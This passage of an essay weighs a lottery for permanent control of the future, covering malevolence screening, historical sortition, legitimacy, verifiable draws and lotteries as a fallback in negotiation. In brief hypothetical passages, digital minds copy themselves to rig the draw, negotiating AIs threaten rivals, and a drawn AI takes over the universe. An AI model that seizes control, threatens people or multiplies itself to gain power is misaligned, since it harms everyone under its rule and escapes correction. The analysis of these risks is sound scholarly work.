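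Wrongly removing harmless people has little effect on these odds. If the test removed half of them instead of a tenth, the chance of a catastrophic ruler would still be only 0.4%. But a test this strict would deny an equal chance to 495 harmless people out of 1,000. Each of them loses only a minute chance when eight billion people are in the draw, whereas a faction that fails the test loses a 20% chance and will probably say that its rivals designed the test to exclude it.

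Dangerous people would be hard to catch, because candidates would certainly practise for the test if the prize were permanent control. If the dangerous ones learn to pass, and the test removes only 20% of them, the chance of a catastrophic ruler is 0.89%, hardly better than with no test. Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop measures of malevolence that people can't manipulate, which could be used for screening. A second test as good as the first would cut the chance to about 0.05%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, and someone who can fool one test can probably fool another.

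Personality tests may also measure the wrong thing. *David Althaus's Shortform* warns that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", which could mean everyone who rejects their ideology. A fanatic could be honest, modest and kind to friends, and so pass every test for malevolence. Other dangers may appear only after the test. Some psychologists think of hubris as a hidden tendency that emerges only once a person has power and few constraints.

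Whoever runs the test also gains power over the result. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) describes how the University of Basel limited this power. Influential families had long interfered in the choice of professors, and in 1718 a law introduced a new procedure. The university first decided which candidates were qualified. If there were more than three, the professors drew lots to divide themselves into three groups, and each group nominated one candidate by secret vote. A final lot chose among the three nominees. To be sure of the post, a family had to control all three groups, and nobody knew in advance which professors would be in each.

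### Random leaders in experiments

Berger and colleagues tested a simplified version of the Basel procedure on 864 students in Zurich. They divided the students into 144 groups of six and gave everyone a 30-question general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups, the person with the highest score became leader. In another third, they drew the leader by lot from the top three scorers, and in the rest they drew from all six members.

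The leader then picked one of four ways to divide some money with the other five. The fairest gave everyone about $23. The researchers counted two as selfish. One gave the leader about $30 and the others about $14 each, and the second gave the leader about $41 and the others about $1 each. The researchers classed a leader as overconfident if the leader overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

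| How the group got its leader | Selfish choices by overconfident leaders | By the other leaders | By all leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues stress the first column of results, where mixing selection with chance cut selfish choices from 39% to 12%. They think winning a contest confirms overconfident people's belief that they are exceptional, while being chosen by lot reminds them that they were lucky. To check whether the contest winners had earned a larger share, they asked another 168 people what division would be appropriate. Few approved of selfish divisions under any selection method.

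The last column, which follows from their regression results, is much less impressive. The mixed method made overconfident leaders less selfish, but the other leaders were more selfish under it, and the totals are almost the same. The researchers regard the behaviour of the less confident leaders as inconclusive and outside their question, but it matters just as much to people who have to live under a leader of either kind. The mixed method also produced less able leaders, who beat their followers by about three and a half correct answers on the quiz, compared with about seven for the top scorers.

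In an older set of experiments on group performance, *Inspecting the emperor's clothes*, Haslam, McGarty and colleagues (1998) asked groups to imagine being stranded in a hostile environment and to rank items by their usefulness for survival. Groups scored higher the closer their rankings were to those of experts. In the first experiment, some groups were led by the person whose surname came first in the alphabet, which served as a random choice. Others were led by the top scorer on a leadership questionnaire, and others chose a leader however they liked. The groups with random leaders did best.

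In the second experiment, groups with randomly chosen leaders also did better than groups with no leader, and their members' own opinions stayed closer to the group's decision. In a third experiment, participants had to guess how the groups had done, and Martin (2003) notes that none of them predicted this result. Haslam and colleagues suggest that leaders chosen on merit may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of common identity.

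A 2004 experiment by Henningsen and others helps show where the benefit comes from. Marsh (2008) explains in *Perceived Random Leader Selection in Work Groups* that every leader was the member whose name came first in the alphabet, but the researchers told some groups that they had picked the leader for leadership ability. These groups felt less united and opposed their leader more often than groups that believed the choice was random. They made worse decisions when the leader's information pointed to the right answer, and better ones when it pointed to the wrong answer. So believing that a leader was chosen at random made people more willing to follow, which helps only if the leader is right.

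Other results are weaker. Marsh compared four groups that built models out of drinking straws and found no significant effects. In the repeated guessing task in *The strength of weak leaders* (2019), teams with random leaders did no worse than the others.

The leaders in these experiments had far less power than an unchecked ruler. Berger and colleagues' session lasted 45 minutes, and the worst a leader could do was keep $41. The survival groups discussed their answers, so a leader with a bad idea had to persuade the others. No leader could punish anyone, change the rules or stay on after the experiment. The experiments also put everyone in the pool automatically, so they give some evidence of how different selection methods affect the person who wins, but not of what kind of person enters a contest for power. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that contests may also attract too many overconfident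 people.

### Rulers chosen by lot

Classical Athens filled its council of 500, its juries and most of its magistracies by lot. An unlucky draw did limited damage, because most officials served only a year and many sat on boards with several colleagues. Athenians examined officials before they took office and audited them afterwards. They elected their generals rather than drawing them by lot, presumably because an incompetent general could lose a war.

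After expelling the Medici in 1494, Florence expanded the pool for its magistracies from about 200 members of the wealthiest families to about 3,200 citizens. But guilds and noble families proposed the candidates, and the final draw included only those the city considered suitable.

Venice used lots to choose the electors, but never the doge. A lot picked the first small group from the Great Council. This group named a larger one, a lot reduced it, and these steps were repeated until 41 electors chose the doge by vote. Nobody could become doge through luck alone, and a rich family couldn't tell in advance whom to bribe. The doge served for life, but powerful councils limited what he could do. Berger and colleagues cite a comparison with Genoa, which introduced lots much later and suffered repeated civil wars between clans while Venice remained stable for centuries. The two cities differed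 in many other ways, so lots may explain only part of Venice's stability.

The Coptic Church does the opposite and leaves the last step to chance. In 2012, a committee reduced the candidates for pope to five, and about 2,400 electors reduced them to three. A blindfolded boy then drew one of the three names from a chalice, and Tawadros II became pope. Since the church had already judged all three fit for the office, no result could have been very bad. The pope also serves for life, but members can leave the church.

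The closest historical parallel to a lottery over rulers took place in Japan, and it went badly. The former shogun Ashikaga Yoshimochi died in 1428 without naming an heir, and his advisers drew lots at a shrine to choose among four of his brothers. They drew the name of Yoshinori, a senior Buddhist monk. The four were eligible by birth, and their religious careers may have looked like evidence of good character. Yoshinori became notorious for harsh and arbitrary punishments. In 1441 a lord who feared he would be the next victim invited him to a banquet and had him killed.

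Yoshinori's rule also casts doubt on the idea that lots make leaders humble. The humbling effect depends on the winner believing that luck decided the result. People who drew lots at a shrine took the result to be the will of a god, and that belief could easily make a ruler more confident. The same might happen with a secular draw if the winner came to see it as destiny.

Most of these officeholders had to leave after a year, share power with others or lead people who could walk away. Yoshinori had fewer limits, and his subjects had to resort to murder to remove him. Lasting control of the future would take away even that remedy, especially if an automated army protected the ruler. MacAskill recommends that major new institutions expire unless their members renew them. His example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders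 began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The factions would be much safer with a draw for a five-year term if they could make sure that the winner left, but in that case they would no longer need to give anyone permanent control.

### Future people, animals and digital minds

Even a draw from "everyone" needs a rule about who counts. If it includes people who haven't been born, trustees would have to hold their tickets. If there will be a thousand future people for each person alive today, and everyone gets one ticket, the trustees would hold about 99.9% of the tickets. Whoever appointed the trustees would then practically choose the ruler.

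Animals raise the same difficulty, since a human would have to rule on behalf of any animal that won. But animals and future people can have a claim to decent treatment without having a ticket. The factions could agree before the draw on protections for them that bind any winner. These protections would help them under every ruler, whereas a ticket would help only if it won.

Digital minds are a harder case because they might be able to govern. MacAskill thinks that almost all future beings will very likely be digital, and that the first laws about their rights could set a precedent for how people treat them. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that even AIs that don't share human preferences will probably be conscious and have learned human moral concepts from their training data. Barnett would grant them some control over the future, as he would grant human children whose values differ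 from his own.

However, a share of control is very different from a chance of complete control, because a society can correct the mistakes of children or AIs who have some influence, but it can't correct a permanent ruler. It is also unclear whether including AIs would make a catastrophic ruler more likely. Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person does, but he is much less certain about AI values than about human ones. An evaluator who fears the worst case may care more about that uncertainty than about how AIs would behave on average.

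### Minds that can be copied

Lotteries have had trouble with duplicate entries before. Elster describes a jury list in Atlantic City that had about 180,000 names for 130,000 eligible people, so almost 40% of them had two chances of selection. A court ruled that this and other flaws violated a defendant's right to a representative jury. The duplicates were clerical errors, and officials could have removed them by checking the names against the people.

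With digital minds, each duplicate could be a real individual. Suppose that eight billion people are in the draw, each mind has one ticket, and a digital mind makes eight billion copies of itself. Together, the copies would have a 50% chance of winning, or 90% if there were 72 billion of them. Other digital minds would have the same reason to multiply, and the lottery would turn into a contest over computing power. Drawing a ballot instead of a name wouldn't help, because that method deals with near-identical alternatives, and here the voters are near-identical.

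Copying can also undo careful screening. If 10 people in a pool of 1,000 would be catastrophic rulers and one of them makes 1,000 copies, the chance of drawing a catastrophic ruler rises from 1% to about 50%. EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* describes a proposal to select only people who score low on measures of malevolence for whole brain emulation, which would recreate a human mind as software. A lottery would have to apply such a test before anyone is copied.

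One solution is to count only minds that existed on a certain date. The organisers would have to choose a date in the past, since announcing a future one would start a rush to make copies. The cutoff would exclude every mind created after it, including human children.

Another option is to make all copies of a mind share its original ticket. Each of a million copies would then have a millionth of the original's chance, and nobody could gain by copying. This seems fair while the copies are still practically the same person, but less fair after they have lived separately for fifty years. Identical twins begin as one embryo, and nobody thinks they should share a vote. But if copies eventually received their own tickets, a faction could make copies early and wait.

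## Making the result binding: equal power, consent and an honest draw

Suppose the factions have settled who may be drawn, and A has won the draw. B, C, D and E now have to decide whether to obey. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, separates two things that A might claim, though A could have an army without having either. *Authority* is the moral power to create duties by giving commands, so that B ought to pay a tax because A demands it. *Legitimacy* is moral permission to give commands and enforce them because of the process that produced them.

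### One ballot per district

In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar (1984) proposed a method for electing legislatures. Citizens vote in local districts as usual, but officials then draw one ballot in each district and give the seat to the candidate named on it.

Suppose voters in each of 100 districts split 60–40 between two parties. Under majority rule, the larger party wins all 100 seats. Under lottery voting, it wins 60 on average, and between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time. The smaller party has less than a 2% chance of winning a majority. Amar calculates that even a party with 5% of the vote would have at least a 90% chance of winning between two and eight seats out of 100, and less than a 0.6% chance of winning none.

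This works because there are many separate draws. If officials drew a single ballot and gave all 100 seats to the party named on it, the larger party would still win 60 seats on average. But it would have either 100 or none, and the smaller party would take complete control 40% of the time. The standard deviation would be 49 seats, compared with about 5 for 100 draws. The factions' hat, like the single ballot, decides everything with one draw.

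Amar rejects lottery voting for governors because "one person cannot be cross-sectional". If 2% of people vote for eccentrics, an assembly of fifty will have about one, who can do little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. In *Lottery Voting*, Amar (1995) again accepts odd results in single districts because the legislature as a whole should be representative.

Amar expects other benefits that also depend on repeating the draw. An incumbent could never be sure of re-election, so a local majority would have reason to treat the minority well. He also opposes using the method for individual bills, because the losers could propose the same bill again the next day. Elections avoid this problem because they take place at fixed intervals, so everybody knows when the losers may try again, but there is no such date when the ruler is permanent.

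Amar worries that voters might all vote for themselves in the hope of winning the office, and suggests ignoring candidates with 1% of the vote or less. That threshold wouldn't affect the five factions, because each would vote for itself and have a fifth of the ballots.

### Whether equal treatment is enough

The best argument that losers should accept a drawn result comes from political equality. Saunders imagines nine voters, five of whom always vote together. Under majority rule the other four each have a vote but no influence, so they can reasonably complain that the procedure is rigged. Equal treatment therefore doesn't require majority rule, and lottery voting treats voters equally by giving each the same chance of deciding the matter.

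Saunders illustrates this with a society in which three-quarters of the people care only about saving money and one-quarter care about beauty. They face four decisions. Majority rule gives all four to the savers, and tossing a coin each time would give the beauty-lovers two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Lottery voting gives the beauty-lovers one on average. They still have a 32% chance of losing all four, but Saunders replies that they can enter the next vote with a real chance of winning.

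The losing factions can't take comfort in this, because there is no next vote. After the draw, four of the five factions are in the position of Saunders's excluded voters. He recommends lottery voting mainly where a minority would otherwise always lose, and thinks it suits groups with high trust and small stakes, such as friends choosing a restaurant. He also wants none of the options to be objectively terrible. The five factions don't trust each other, the stakes are very high, and some of the possible rulers may be terrible.

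Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, challenges the argument from fairness more directly. He argues that if fairness alone gave a vote its authority, a group could toss a coin between the options instead, because "nothing could be fairer". But he assumes that people would have no strong moral reason to obey a policy chosen by coin toss. He concludes that democracy's authority must rest on something more, and he thinks this is partly its tendency to reach better decisions than chance would.

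Estlund's assumption is open to question, since people often feel bound by a coin toss, for example over who bats first. But they usually toss coins when everyone could accept either result. His point is much more convincing when one option is far worse than another.

Saunders agrees that fairness alone can't justify democracy, but lottery voting differs from a coin toss because it selects an option that a voter chose deliberately and gives popular options a better chance. Neither difference helps justify drawing from a hat, because each faction votes for itself.

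In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund also considers a rule he calls Queen for a Day, under which a randomly drawn citizen decides each issue. He says he knows of no strong moral argument for preferring ordinary voting. But the rule may produce worse decisions. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the Queen is right 60% of the time, while a majority of 101 independent voters is right about 98% of the time. Estlund doubts that real voters meet the conditions for this calculation, so he leaves the comparison open.

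Supporters of a lottery over rulers might welcome his verdict, but the Queen decides only one issue and then goes back to being a citizen. If she decides badly, a different person will probably decide the next issue, whereas a permanent ruler's poor judgement affects every later decision.

Showing that A is the wisest ruler wouldn't establish A's authority either. Estlund's reply to anyone who claims to rule because they know best is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that a justification for political power has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. This helps defenders of the draw a little, because they don't have to claim that the winner knows best, but they still have to explain why the winner should have authority.

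### Living under the winner

Equal treatment in the draw may be the wrong kind of equality. Marmor argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that an authority's legitimacy depends partly on fairness, which in politics requires an equal distribution of political power. Random dictatorship gives everyone an equal chance of ruling, but whoever is drawn then holds all the power.

Reiff (2009) argues in *Proportionality, winner take all, and distributive justice* that when two people have equally strong claims to something they could divide, we normally think they should get equal shares, not equal chances of having it all. This gives a reason to doubt defenders who say that an equal chance is another form of equal distribution. He counts political power among the goods his argument covers, so anyone who wants a single winner must justify not dividing it.

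The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more basic objection. On his view, being free means not being subject to another person's unchecked will. A slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master could stop being kind at any time. If five people drew lots to decide which of them would own the other four, each would have an equal chance of being the master, but four of them would still end up as slaves. Similarly, B's 20% chance of ruling doesn't check A's power once A has won.

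Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, is concerned with relations of superiority and inferiority between people. These relations also exist after the draw, whatever the odds were before it. His objection could apply even if Pettit's had been answered. If a powerful court could stop A from abusing anyone, B might be safe from A's whims, but B's people would still take orders from A's people forever.

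Neither objection has much force against lottery voting itself. The voter whose ballot is drawn doesn't govern anyone, and their special influence ends as soon as an official reads the ballot. The objections are stronger when the draw picks a person or group who will go on making decisions.

### Which replies survive permanence

Defenders can say that the winner rules by consent, because the losers agreed to the draw. Consent does sometimes create authority. Estlund points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical expertise. But a patient can withdraw consent or change doctors. Agreeing to obey a permanent ruler is more like selling oneself into slavery, an agreement that many people think can't be binding. The agreement also probably came from the factions' leaders, not from each of their followers.

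Perhaps people who refused would still be bound, because they ought to have agreed. Estlund calls this idea *normative consent*. In a doctoral dissertation, Hall argues that it can't establish political authority, and that even if it could, it would bind people to whichever procedure best solved the moral problem. On that view, faction B might have a duty to join a draw if the only alternative were a devastating war, but it would have none if a workable council were available.

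Short terms answer the objections much better than permanent control, which leaves each faction with an 80% chance of never ruling. If the factions held a new draw every year, any one of them would have only about a 1% chance of going twenty years without a turn. Each ruler would also have to think about how the next one might behave.

The losers might instead have the power to remove a ruler who governs badly. Zakaras, in *Lot and Democratic Representation*, observes that those in power are somewhat accountable just because voters can remove them. This power could work just as well against a ruler chosen by lot, but the winner's control would then last only as long as the losers tolerated it, so this reply is also incompatible with permanent rule.

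Limits on the office are the only safeguard here that could last as long as the ruler. Saunders, for example, would let courts strike down unjust results of lottery voting, just as they strike down unjust laws passed by a majority. The factions could agree that no ruler may kill, imprison or silence the losers. But someone else must be able to enforce that agreement, for centuries, against a ruler who may control the army. So these limits can work only if the winner gets less than complete control.

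In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that democratic institutions correct policy errors and make promises to share wealth more believable, which reduces the risk of revolution. A society without such checks gives up these advantages, which they expect to remain in the far future. A ruler whom nobody can check may sincerely promise to share, but the losers cannot enforce the promise.

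### Rule by lot without a winner

Some modern supporters of choosing rulers by lot avoid these problems by drawing many people rather than a single winner. The best-known proposal is the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's *lottocracy*. It replaces an elected legislature with many chambers, each responsible for one subject, such as agriculture or health. Each chamber has about 300 members drawn by lot from the adult population. They serve three-year terms, with a third leaving each year, and hear from experts before deciding.

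If a fifth of the population belongs to faction A, a chamber of 300 will have about 60 members from A. The number will fall between 46 and 74 about 96% of the time, and A has almost no chance of getting a majority by luck. Even if one chamber made terrible decisions, it would control only one subject and its members would soon leave office.

Porter and Gibbons explain in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that Guerrero objects to elections mainly because powerful interests often capture the winners. In *Ensuring Fair Value*, Scott uses Guerrero's model to argue that choosing legislators by lot protects a legislature from capture better than elections do. Both arguments support drawing many people for a short time. A single permanent ruler would be a much easier target, since anyone who won that ruler's favour would keep it for as long as the ruler wished.

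### Why the strong would agree

So far the factions have been about equally powerful. If A is much stronger than the others, it may see no reason to accept a 20% chance of ruling. Suppose that in a war A would have a 60% chance of winning control and the others 10% each. As before, ruling is worth 100 and being ruled is worth 10, and the war would reduce each faction's payoff by *c*.

For A, fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 − *c*, or 64 − *c*, and the hat is worth 28, so A prefers the hat only if *c* is more than 36. For each of the others, fighting is worth 19 − *c*, so they would prefer the hat even if *c* were zero.

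A also has to keep its word after losing. Obeying the winner is worth 10 to A, so A will fight unless *c*, the cost of war, is more than 54. If *c* is between 36 and 54, A would prefer a draw that everyone respects to a war, but would still start a war if it lost. A might agree to the draw when *c* is below 36 too, since it could accept the result if it won and fight if it lost. The others should therefore trust A's consent only if *c* is above 54 or A gives up its weapons before the draw. But someone else would then have to hold the weapons, and could use them to take control.

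The factions could give A a 60% chance in the draw and the others 10% each. Each faction would then have the same chance of winning as in a war, without the harm of fighting one, so all of them should prefer the draw. However, the losers would not have had an equal chance. A would probably have won a war anyway, which gives them a prudent reason to accept the result but hardly a reason to think that A has a right to rule. Estlund similarly asks whether seeking a standard that everyone will accept is anything more than giving in to a threat of force.

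The threat also undermines the weaker factions' consent. If E joined the draw only because A was about to attack, E could later say it had no real choice, and people don't usually consider promises made under threat binding. An equal draw has the best claim to everyone's consent when the factions are about equally strong, or when none of them knows which is strongest.

### People who were never asked

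Unborn people cannot consent to a permanent ruler, but they will make up nearly everyone who lives under one. The philosopher John Rawls offers one way to decide what could bind them. As Porter and Gibbons explain, he thought that people choosing principles of justice must agree on ones they would want all previous generations to have followed.

This test doesn't automatically rule out a draw. Porter and Gibbons use it to argue that justice may not always require democracy. Every generation would want earlier ones to have avoided destroying humanity, but democracies may be bad at preventing distant, unlikely and complicated disasters because voters are often ill-informed and politicians care about the next election. If the only alternative to the hat were a war that would kill everyone, later generations would presumably be glad that their ancestors had drawn lots.

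But the same argument counts strongly against making the result permanent. Porter and Gibbons say that nobody yet knows which political system best protects humanity, so they want societies to experiment, including with some undemocratic systems. A permanent ruler would end the experiment after one attempt. They also count irreversible universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, and one unlucky draw could cause it. People living two centuries later would surely prefer an arrangement they could change.

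### Checking the draw

Losers who are willing to accept a fair result still need to know that the draw was fair. Amar cites the US draft lottery for the Vietnam War as dramatic evidence that lots can spread a burden evenly across society, but the drawing of 1 December 1969 was badly flawed.

The 1969 US draft lottery assigned each birthday a number that determined when the government would call up men born on that day. Staff put the 366 dates in capsules and added them to a box one month at a time, mixing each new month with the earlier ones. This mixed January's capsules many times, but December's only once. They then poured the capsules into a bowl, and people drew them by hand. Dates late in the year tended to be drawn early.

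In a fair drawing, each month's average number should be close to 183.5. January's average was 201 and December's was about 122. The government eventually called men with numbers up to 195, which covered 26 of December's 31 dates but only 14 of January's. A fair drawing would produce a trend this strong less than once in a thousand times. There is no sign that anyone intended it. For the next drawing, in 1970, officials used two drums, one for dates and one for numbers, and loaded both in random order.

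Statisticians could detect the problem because the drawing produced 366 results. A lottery over rulers produces only one name, which is not enough to test whether the slips were well mixed. Losers who suspect foul play have good reason to demand another draw, so people must be able to verify from the procedure itself that the draw was honest.

One solution, called *commit-and-reveal*, lets the factions create the random number together:

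1. Each faction secretly picks a number from 0 to 4 at random, along with a long string of random characters.
2. It puts both through a *hash function*, a public formula that produces a kind of digital fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the number, and the faction can't find another number and string that would match it.
3. Once all five fingerprints are public, the factions reveal their numbers and strings, and everyone checks that they match.
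4. The factions add up the five numbers and divide by five. A remainder of 0 means that A wins, 1 means B, and so on.

If the numbers are 3, 0, 4, 1 and 4, the total is 12, the remainder is 2 and C wins. Any faction can guarantee a fair draw by picking its own number at random and keeping it secret, even if the other four are working together.

The last faction to reveal its number can work out the result before the others. If it has lost, it could claim a computer failure and refuse to continue. If the others then started again, and it couldn't repeat the trick, its chance of winning would rise from 20% to 36%. The factions can prevent this by splitting each secret number into coded pieces in advance, so that any three factions can recover it together.

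They could also use a *public randomness beacon*, a service that publishes random numbers on a fixed schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run one that publishes a number every minute. The factions would first agree on a future time and a formula for turning that minute's number into a name. When the number appears, everyone can calculate the winner. This is simpler, but the factions have to trust the beacon's operator, who could choose a number that favours one faction. They can reduce this risk by combining numbers from several beacons run by rival organisations, provided each operator has published a fingerprint of its number beforehand and can't back out after seeing the other numbers.

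## Using the lottery as a fallback for negotiation instead of holding it

The five factions could set a date for the draw and negotiate until then, to avoid missing a compromise they would all prefer to the draw. The draw would be their disagreement point, meaning they would hold it only if the talks failed.

### Negotiating before the draw

In an online discussion in January 2010, Wei Dai proposed a scheme of this kind for building an AI that represents a group of people. The standard utilitarian method averages the members' utilities, which requires a common scale for different people's utilities. Dai's scheme avoids the need for one:

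1. Build one AI for each member of the group and give it that member's utility function.
2. Set a date on which a random draw will pick one of the AIs to take over the universe.
3. Until that date, let the AIs negotiate about what the winner will do, and help them enforce their agreements if necessary.

If the talks fail, each AI has an equal chance of shaping everything according to one person's values. If they succeed, all the AIs have agreed to the same plan, so it no longer matters which one wins the lottery. Dai's argument about a single world order relied on the same fallback.

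The draw is worth 28 to each of the five factions, so a negotiator for any of them would accept a plan worth more than 28 to that faction and refuse one worth less. No faction can expect less from negotiating than from the draw, and nobody has to decide whether 28 means as much to A as to B.

But the winner may not keep the agreement. If A promises a council worth 91 to everyone and then wins, it can get 100 by breaking its promise. In Dai's scheme, a supervising process runs the talks and releases the winner, so that process could refuse to release an AI that wasn't bound by the agreement. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that superintelligent AI could also make contracts unbreakable. Factions without such technology would do better to cancel the draw as soon as they agree and never give anyone sole control.

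Others in the 2010 discussion raised several objections, including that people could misreport what they want. Someone who wants six units of a good could program their AI to want twelve, then "give up" six in return for concessions on something else. Dai replied that this is a standard problem in bargaining theory, and that AIs will have to solve it anyway if they are to negotiate with each other. Dai may be right, but the scheme still has no solution of its own.

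Another objection was that powerful people would never agree to an equal chance. Dai answered that the group could use unequal chances and still negotiate in the same way. A later experiment by Heitzig and co-authors provides some evidence for the objection. A sizable fraction of participants preferred a voting method that used chance to ordinary plurality voting for allocating money, but those in the majority strongly preferred majoritarian methods.

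The AIs might also make threats. A's AI could announce that if it wins, it will make life unbearable for everyone who refused its terms. Dai proposed that each AI value any outcome worse than the draw the same as the draw itself. B's AI would then see no loss in ignoring the threat.

The floor must apply to whole plans, such as "refuse A's terms and take the draw", rather than to each possible result separately. If B's AI applied it to each result, it would count being ruled by a rival as 28 instead of 10 and value the draw at 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 28 = 42.4. It would then refuse a council worth 35, even though the draw is really worth only 28 to B. Even when applied to whole plans, the floor protects only the negotiation. If A wins the draw and carries out its threat anyway, B's people suffer just as much as they would have without the floor.

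### How the fallback shapes the agreement

Several plans may be better than the draw for everyone, and the parties will disagree about which to choose. The best-known answer is the *Nash bargaining solution*, after the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement point and selects the plan with the largest product. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only this solution satisfies:

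- Rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't change the result.
- No other available plan is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties in identical positions get the same utility.
- Removing a plan that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the result.

Because of the first condition, the parties don't need a common scale. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the same plan still has the largest product.

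Suppose Ann and Bob have three options. Ann's favourite, a, is worth 1 to her and 0 to Bob. Bob's favourite, b, is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to him. A compromise, c, is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.6 to Bob. A fair draw between a and b is worth 0.5 to each.

Choosing c for certain gives a product of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Bob gains much less than Ann from this, and they can raise the product by giving him a small chance of b. If c has probability p and b has the rest, Ann expects 0.9p and Bob expects 1 − 0.4p. The product of their gains is

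(0.9p − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.4p),

which is largest when p is about 0.90. Ann then expects about 0.81 and Bob about 0.64. So the agreement still involves a little chance, but Bob no longer risks living under a. If Ann could make Bob a small concession instead, they might not need any chance at all.

Other fallbacks lead to other agreements:

| If the talks fail | Worth to Ann and Bob | Agreement | Worth to Ann and Bob |
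|---|---|---|---|
| They hold a fair draw | 0.5, 0.5 | c 90%, b 10% | 0.81, 0.64 |
| They hold a draw that favours Bob 70 to 30 | 0.3, 0.7 | c 54%, b 46% | 0.49, 0.78 |
| They fight a war that hurts Ann more | 0.1, 0.4 | c 81%, b 19% | 0.73, 0.68 |
| Each gets their worst result | 0, 0 | c for certain | 0.9, 0.6 |
| Ann rules | 1, 0 | a for certain | 1, 0 |

In the last row, Ann already has everything she wants, so Bob can't offer her anything. A draw creates room for a bargain because it makes both of them unsure of winning. But they must believe that the draw would be held if the talks failed. If everyone expects a war instead, the war is the true disagreement point, even if the parties have agreed in writing to a draw.

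Using the fair draw as a fallback also favors whoever would rule more harshly. Suppose that living under Ann would be worth −1 to Bob instead of 0. The draw is then worth 0 to him and still 0.5 to her, and the Nash solution becomes c for certain. Ann's expected utility rises from 0.81 to 0.9 and Bob's falls from 0.64 to 0.6. Ann gains this advantage without threatening Bob if she would be a cruel ruler, or if he only believes she would. Dai's floor doesn't help, because the draw already includes the risk of her rule. But if Ann and Bob could guarantee that the winner wouldn't push the other below 0, they would return to the original agreement.

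Bob can gain by lying too. If he convinces Ann that c is worth only 0.4 to him, the calculation gives c a probability of 69%. His true expected utility rises to 0.72, and hers falls to about 0.63. The more he understates the value of c, the better he does, until he claims 0.1 or less. At that point the compromise no longer seems to offer any joint gain over the draw, and he is left with 0.5. A failed bluff could be disastrous if the real stake is permanent control.

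An equal division of resources could also be the fallback, since it too treats people equally. In the earlier example with square-root utility, it was worth 0.45 to each faction, while the draw was worth 0.2. A worse fallback puts more pressure on the factions to agree, but leaves them worse off if they don't. Suppose a compromise is worth 0.9 to each faction, and they would reach it 80% of the time if failure meant an equal division. Each faction could then expect 0.81. With the draw as the fallback, they would have to reach the compromise 87% of the time to do as well.

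Dividing control can also be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between a moral theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If the donor spends half the money according to each theory, one half goes to fertility treatment and the other to contraception, and the effects cancel out. By either theory, spending all of it on bed nets against malaria would have been better. Factions that each controlled a fifth of the world could likewise spend much of their share undoing each other's work. The draw seems the better fallback when a division would lead to this, or when the factions can't divide control.

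### A vote with the draw as its fallback

A group can build the same fallback into a voting rule. In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) describe a rule in which each voter secretly submits two ballots. One names an option the voter would accept as a consensus, and the other names the voter's favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the group uses random dictatorship, drawing one favourite ballot at random to decide the winner.

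In their example, ten people choose between A, the status quo; B, a proposed change; and C, an amended version of B. Six people like A best and four like B best, but all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. If failure to agree means keeping the status quo or taking a majority vote, A wins, so the six will block C. If it means drawing a ballot at random, the six must choose between C for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, so all ten have reason to support C.

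In the earlier example, two voters each value the compromise z at 0.9. If both name z on their consensus ballots, each gets 0.9. If either names something else, they hold the draw and each expects 0.5, so a voter who blocks z lowers their own expected value by 0.4. As in any random dictatorship, the voters also have no reason to lie about their favourites. And because the ballots are secret, nobody can frighten the others by proving that they have named something horrible.

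But the voters can also get stuck. If each expects the other to name their own favourite as the consensus, switching to z alone achieves nothing, so neither has a reason to switch and they end up with the draw. Heitzig and Simmons solve this by assuming that voters can talk beforehand and that any group may change its plans together. They prove that if some option is at least as good as the draw for everyone and better for someone, the only stable plans choose such options and can't be improved for one voter without harming another. The voters don't need a binding contract, because once they expect consensus, blocking it would only hurt them.

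The result assumes that everyone knows what the others want. The rule is fragile in large groups. If 100 people all want the same compromise, but each has a 1% chance of marking the wrong box, they will fail to agree 63% of the time. A single person who prefers the draw can also force everyone to hold it.

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) describes a variant in which voters rate every option instead of negotiating a compromise. Officials draw a proposed consensus and adopt it if everyone prefers it to the fallback lottery. Voters then do best to rate the options honestly, but they can again gain by being harsh when they name a favourite. Heitzig and Simmons note that naming a more extreme favourite makes the fallback worse for the others, so a compromise looks better to them.

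Another of their variants stops holdouts from blocking everyone else. Voters state which compromises they would accept and how much support a compromise needs before they will join in. In one example, nine of ten people are willing to cooperate. Two compromises that all nine accept split a 90% chance of being chosen, and the holdout's favourite gets the other 10%. This is reasonable for an ordinary decision, but for permanent control it would leave a 10% chance that the person least willing to compromise decides everything.

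Heitzig and Simmons also ran simulations in which voters prefer options closer to their own position. With 100 voters, three options and one common set of assumptions, an average of 71% of the voters preferred the most widely acceptable compromise to the draw. With 24 options, the average was 92%. The factions should therefore propose as many plans as they can before deciding that no compromise exists.

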